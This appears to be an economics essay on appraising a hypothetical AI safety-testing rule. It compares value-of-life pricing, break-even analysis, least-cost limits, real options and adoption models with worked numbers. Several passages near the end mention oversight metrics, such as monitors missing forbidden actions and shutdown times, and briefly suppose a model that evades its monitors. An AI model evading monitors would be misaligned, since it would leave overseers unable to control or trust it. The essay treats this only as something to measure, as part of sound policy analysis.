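Full pricing puts a dollar value on everything the rule does, including any catastrophe it might prevent. If the rule lowers the chance that AI kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, it prevents 340,000 expected deaths:

0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

Each person gets $10,000 worth of safety for $29, so the benefit is 340 times the cost. The change in risk is small enough for the ordinary value of a statistical life to apply. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result.

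| Changed assumption | Benefit | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 trillion | Yes |
| $1.34 million per life, the lowest of EPA's 26 estimates | $456 billion | Yes |
| The catastrophe would come in 30 years, discounted at 7% | $447 billion | Yes |
| The rule cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | Yes |
| The rule cuts the risk by 1 in a million | $3.4 billion | No |
| The rule also delays, by a year, AI that would prevent a fifth of all deaths | −$2.6 trillion | No |

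The value of a life and the discount rate, which economists argue about most, do not change the conclusion. Even with the lowest value and the 7% rate together, the benefit is $60 billion. Counting people in other countries would raise the benefit to $80 trillion, and including later generations would raise it further.

Whether the rule's benefits exceed its cost can depend on how much it reduces the risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million. If they are right, the rule could not cover its cost by then even if it eliminated the risk. The specialists' estimate was 200 times higher, and if they are right, removing 1.5% of the risk would be enough.

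Delay can also reverse the result. About 3 million Americans die each year, so postponing for a year an AI system that would prevent a fifth of those deaths would result in 600,000 deaths, more than the rule prevents. Few people expect a round of tests to take a year or AI to cut deaths so quickly, but an appraisal that includes only the testers' wages may omit the largest cost.

The rule might even raise the risk, for example if it slows careful companies and lets a careless one get ahead. Suppose it will either lower or raise the risk by 0.1 points. If the two are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero and the rule fails. If the odds are 51 to 49 in its favour, the expected benefit is $68 billion and the rule passes easily. No expert can tell 50-50 odds from 51-49 odds on a question like this, so the $3.4 trillion figure is much less reliable than it looks.

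Better evidence on what rules achieve would help more than better estimates of the value of a life. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising measures, because their effectiveness was still uncertain. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This can expose careless reasoning, but it cannot supply data that none of the experts has.

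### Break-even analysis

An agency that does not trust any estimate of the cut in risk can work backwards from the cost:

$10 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 3 in a million

The rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by at least that much, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Officials can judge in steps whether it will. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a developer would otherwise release a catastrophically dangerous model during the decade. If the tests detect 30% of such models, and developers fix or withdraw half of those in time, then

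0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150 in a million

which is fifty times the break-even point. If the chance of a dangerous release is 1 in 100,000, the result is 1.5 in a million and the rule fails. A specialist in testing can argue about the 30% without having any view on human extinction.

The method's great weakness is that nearly any rule passes. A rule costing $1 trillion, a hundred times as much as the testing programme, would break even if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, less than a third of the cut assumed above. When the possible loss is enormous, almost any cost looks small beside it, and it is hard to prove that a rule will not lower the risk by a few in a million. Broughel's *Rules for Robots* warns regulators to avoid "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a mugger promises an absurdly large reward for someone's wallet, and the victim hands it over because even a tiny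 chance of the reward seems worth the money. The same reasoning can work against a rule. If the testing programme had a side effect that raised the risk by 3 in a million, perhaps by creating a store of dangerous test results for spies to steal, the expected loss would equal the programme's cost.

Break-even analysis also cannot rank rival rules. In this invented comparison, the last two columns contain facts that the agency does not know:

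| Rule | Cost | Break-even cut in risk | Actual cut in risk | Actual net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | $0.1 billion | 0.03 in a million | None | −$0.1 billion |
| Testing | $10 billion | 3 in a million | 10 in a million | $24 billion |
| Licensing | $50 billion | 15 in a million | 100 in a million | $290 billion |

Warning labels have the lowest break-even point but achieve nothing, and licensing is by far the best rule despite having the highest. An agency that always chose the rule with the lowest break-even point would pick the cheapest one.

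A RAND study of March 2026 used break-even analysis to examine whether the United States could justify a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the study tested this "across various plausible assumptions about AI risks, benefits, and costs". Varying all three is sensible, because research can pay off without preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a programme costs $50 billion and makes AI reliable enough to add $20 billion of useful work. It then has to recover only $30 billion through safety, so the break-even cut in catastrophe risk falls from 15 in a million to 9 in a million.

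In an earlier RAND report, published in October 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied the method to less extreme events. They examined what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. To build plausible AI scenarios, they used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) reports that the costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, and that even the largest incidents would fall well short of a national catastrophe.

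People can check whether the testing rule prevents such incidents. Its benefits would equal its costs if it prevented one $1 billion accident a year for ten years, whatever anyone believes about extinction. Jackson thinks frequent accidents may be inevitable. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody can foresee. If so, officials will soon have records of how often such accidents happen and what they cost.

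Appraising prevention and response together also helps avoid double counting their benefits. Suppose an accident that would cost $20 billion has a 10% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $2 billion. Tests that halve the chance would save $1 billion a year, as would emergency plans that halve the damage. Together they would save only $1.5 billion, because once the tests have halved the expected loss, the plans can halve only the remaining $1 billion. For extinction, prevention is the only option, because nobody would be left to carry out emergency plans.

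### A fixed limit at the lowest cost

Since 2009, Britain has based the carbon values it uses to appraise policies on the cost of meeting its own emissions targets. Before that, it used estimates of the damage from climate change, which varied enormously. Officials now rank the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive and go down the list until the cuts are enough to meet the target. The cost per tonne of the last measure they need becomes the carbon value, which every department uses. The central value published in 2021 for emissions in 2030 was £280 a tonne, within a range of £140 to £420. A rail project that cuts emissions is therefore a good buy at £200 a tonne but not at £500.

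For AI, the government might decide that new measures have to lower the chance of everyone's death over the decade by 60 in a million. Four invented measures are available, and for simplicity their effects add up:

| Measure | Total cost | Cut in risk, per million | Cost per 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security against theft of models | $2 billion | 20 | $0.1 billion |
| Safety testing | $10 billion | 25 | $0.4 billion |
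| Emergency shutdown systems | $12 billion | 15 | $0.8 billion |
| Licences for advanced chips | $40 billion | 20 | $2 billion |

The cheapest way to meet the target is to adopt the first three measures, which together cost $24 billion, so testing is worthwhile. If the target were only 20 in a million, security alone would meet it and the testing rule would be a waste of money. Unlike break-even analysis, this method compares the rule with the alternatives.

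The last measure needed to meet the target sets a shadow price of $0.8 billion for each 1-in-a-million cut in risk. Full pricing values the same cut at $3.4 billion, because it prevents 340 expected deaths, and would also justify the chip licences. A target that sounds strict may therefore protect people less than pricing risk at the ordinary value of a statistical life would. Officials should check for this before they announce a limit.

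The British system works because Parliament has the authority to set a target and officials can estimate emissions. Parliament wrote a long-term target into law in 2008 and approves a limit for each five-year period, with advice from an independent committee. AI has no comparable system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that governments have not agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, and calls for democratic deliberation about acceptable levels of harm to human life. It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where Cold War risk analyses set the levels that societies still use for dangerous technology.

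In the United States, Congress could set a limit with advice from a permanent expert committee, and an agency could turn it into requirements. Letting AI companies set the limit would be a mistake, because they receive much of the gain from a laxer one and bear only part of the harm. One country's limit would not protect its people from systems built elsewhere, just as one country's carbon target does not stop global warming.

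Measuring compliance is harder still, because AI lacks a unit like the tonne of carbon. Nuclear regulators, who also cannot observe the risk of a disaster directly, estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. American guidelines aim for less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model. An agency would have to set limits on things auditors can check, such as the share of forbidden actions that monitors miss or the time staff need to shut a system down. Those limits would be useful safety standards, but the agency could not show that they correspond to a risk of 60 in a million.

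A fixed limit may also become harder to keep. In the model in Sytsma (2026), *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, better hardware and algorithms reduce the cost of copying a dangerous capability. More people then find it worth acquiring, and their number increasingly exceeds what the authorities will tolerate. For example, if copying a model costs $800 million today and the cost halves every year, in three years it will cost no more than the benefit to a group that would gain $100 million from having the model. By then, a rule that covers only the most capable models would no longer cover that one. The cost of holding the limit would rise, and the agency would have to recalculate its shadow price every few years, as Britain does for carbon.

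### What it is worth to wait and learn

The three methods so far treat the rule as a single decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why that can be a mistake when one choice is irreversible. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there next year, but one that builds the dam cannot get the valley back. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has extra value because the government can still act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a government that is indifferent to risk. Economists now call such a choice a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later.

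Suppose a developer has a new AI system with a 95% chance of being safe. If it is safe, releasing it brings $40 billion in the first year and $400 billion after that. If it is dangerous, releasing it kills 500,000 people, a loss of $5 trillion. A year of testing costs $10 billion and, we assume for now, shows for certain whether the system is safe.

| Decision | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
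|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $440 billion | −$5,000 billion | $168 billion |
| Wait a year, then release anyway | $400 billion | −$5,000 billion | $130 billion |
| Test for a year, release only if safe | $390 billion | −$10 billion | $370 billion |

An analyst who asked only whether the benefits of release exceeded its costs would approve it immediately, since the gain is $168 billion. Testing first is worth $202 billion more than releasing immediately. Waiting without learning anything is worse than releasing now, so all of the gain from testing comes from being able to act on the result.

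The case for waiting also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to limit the damage to $200 billion, immediate release would be the better choice, worth $408 billion. The tests are worth the wait even if they catch only about one dangerous system in five. False alarms matter less here, since wrongly holding back 10% of safe systems would cost $38 billion.

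Waiting can also remove options. During the year of testing, a competitor might release a similar system untested. If the system is dangerous, the catastrophe then happens anyway. If it is safe, suppose the first developer loses half of its later gains to the competitor. Testing is still the better choice unless the chance of such a release exceeds 46%. The chance could well be that high in a close race between companies, which is a reason to apply the rule to every company and to seek agreement with other countries. The $40 billion lost by waiting includes the harm to patients who die before a treatment arrives.

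### Who should wait?

Opponents of new AI rules use the same theory to argue that governments should wait. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, treats a decision not to pass an AI bill as a real option, because legislators can see where problems arise before they act. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants agencies to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while they gather evidence. It argues that early rules can shape an industry for years after the reasons for them no longer apply.

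ICLE's best example is private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing detailed safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft until 2023, unless a serious accident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. The industry grew, and the agency now has flight records to base its standards on.

The precedent supports the invented rule better than it supports waiting. Throughout those years, the agency licensed each launch and enforced safety standards for the general public. It held off only on rules to protect passengers, who had agreed to the danger. A catastrophic AI failure would mostly kill people who, like the public under the flight path, had never agreed to the danger. The argument for waiting is much stronger for rules on recruitment or lending software, where a mistake harms people but a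 government can correct it.

*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governments facing very uncertain forecasts about AI, falls between these positions. It recommends avoiding too much regulation in the short term while building up the information and legal powers a government would need to act quickly later. This is sensible because a government without skilled testers can't really choose to regulate next year, whatever the law says. But if a company publishes a dangerous model in the meantime, no government can recall the copies. The invented rule would itself provide information, and its $10 billion cost is small compared with losses that could not be undone.

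### Slow adoption in a growing economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the argument to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually prove to have disastrous uses, in which case the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have switched by then cannot switch back, and the annual damage is one to five times the industry's output.

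Society learns by watching. The chance μ that a disaster is coming falls as long as nothing happens:

change in μ per year = −0.05 × μ × (1 − μ)

It falls from 20% to 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. An industry should switch once its gain in output this year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. Adoption should therefore proceed from the least harmful uses to the most harmful. The table applies their formula, with the old technology growing at 2% a year. They use a discount rate of 4%, and the last two columns show the effect of 5%.

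| Growth of the new technology | First use (4%) | Last use (4%) | First use (5%) | Last use (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 43 | year 14 | year 36 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 59 | year 7 | year 32 |

Their most surprising result is that it can be better to adopt a better technology more slowly. At a discount rate of 4%, the faster-growing technology takes almost 60 years to spread everywhere, compared with about 40 for the slower-growing one. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

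The table shows how fragile this result is. It reverses at a discount rate of 5%, where the faster technology should spread everywhere sooner than the slower one. This happens because the model divides future damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. In the 3.8% case at a discount rate of 4%, that gap is only 0.2 percentage points, which multiplies one year's damage by 500. The model does not work if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot be used for the growth rates of 10% or 30% that other economists have assumed for AI. It also measures damage in units of output, which suits disasters with survivors better than extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman call for caution because their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

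The case for going gradually holds up better than these dates, and so does their point that companies will move too fast if they bear only part of the damage. They suggest a tax equal to the expected damage that companies do not bear, or a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries use the technology freely and keeps it out of high-risk ones until it has proved fairly safe. Unlike a single tax rate, a sandbox can correct the order in which industries adopt AI. For instance, a social media company may profit from disinformation that damages democracy, so it would be among the first to adopt AI when it should be among the last. *Artificial intelligence*, a review by New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, also favours sandboxes and staged release because the harms may be irreversible.

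The model assumes that society learns equally fast no matter how few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse if people discover harms mainly through use, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner. This argument is convincing for harms such as bad medical advice or biased lending. If harm grew in proportion to the number of users, releasing the system in the two-period example to 1% of its users would put only $2.5 billion at risk on average, and might reveal more than $10 billion of laboratory tests would. The argument is unconvincing for an AI model that can design a contagious virus, because one user is enough to cause a catastrophe, which may be the first evidence of harm.

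A second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Here too the size of the loss matters, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe and has no financial reason to worry about the other $4.5 trillion. Liability and testing therefore suit different dangers, and the invented rule covers those for which liability fails.

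### Gibson and Tang's recommendations

Gibson and Tang (2025), two researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School, give the fullest advice on appraising such rules. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not easily fit rules that combine great uncertainty with "near-existential risk". They consider break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle, and think policymakers should err on the side of caution. They borrow the ideas of a standard measure of risk and more careful qualitative reasoning from environmental appraisal. They would treat a regulation as an investment that the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon.

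The last recommendation is the most useful, and its value is easy to show. Suppose the invented rule costs $1 billion a year, and after two years the agency will know whether the tests work, with an even chance either way. If it abandons useless tests at that point, the expected cost falls from $10 billion to $6 billion:

$2 billion + 0.5 × $8 billion = $6 billion

Dropping useless tests loses no benefits, and it lowers the break-even cut in risk from 3 in a million to less than 2. But agencies rarely abandon rules once companies and officials have built their work around them, so the agency should write the conditions for ending or widening the programme into the rule at the start. It might, for example, end the programme if the tests miss most of the dangerous abilities that auditors deliberately plant in trial models, and widen it if monitors begin to miss more forbidden actions.

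Caution and flexibility are also incomplete without each other. A government that keeps its options open still has to decide what developers may do in the meantime. For the most capable models, requiring testing before release is usually the easier choice to reverse. But a government guided only by caution would never have a reason to relax the rule.

The standard measure of risk is the least practical of their proposals for now. Environmental officials can add methane and carbon dioxide emissions into one total because scientists have worked out how much each gas warms the planet. Nobody knows how many failed security audits are as bad as one model that evades its monitors, and a single score would hide that ignorance. Until someone does, an agency would do better to publish the separate measurements and explain in words how it weighed them.

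| Method | What it needs | What it decides | What it leaves out | Result for the testing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pricing | The cut in risk, a value per life and the cost of delay | Whether benefits exceed costs, and which rule is best | How weak the evidence for the cut in risk is | Passes by $3.39 trillion if the risk falls by 0.1 points and delay costs nothing |
| Break-even analysis | The rule's cost and a value per life | How much the rule has to achieve | Whether it will achieve that, and whether another rule is better | Passes if the risk falls by more than 3 in a million |
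| Fixed limit at least cost | An agreed limit, and the cost and effect of each measure | The cheapest way to meet the limit | Whether the limit is right | Passes if cheaper measures cannot meet the limit alone |
| Real options | The chance of learning, what each choice makes irreversible and the cost of waiting | When to act and when to review | How to value extinction, and what competitors will do | Passes if tests catch about a fifth of dangerous systems and competitors are unlikely to release first |
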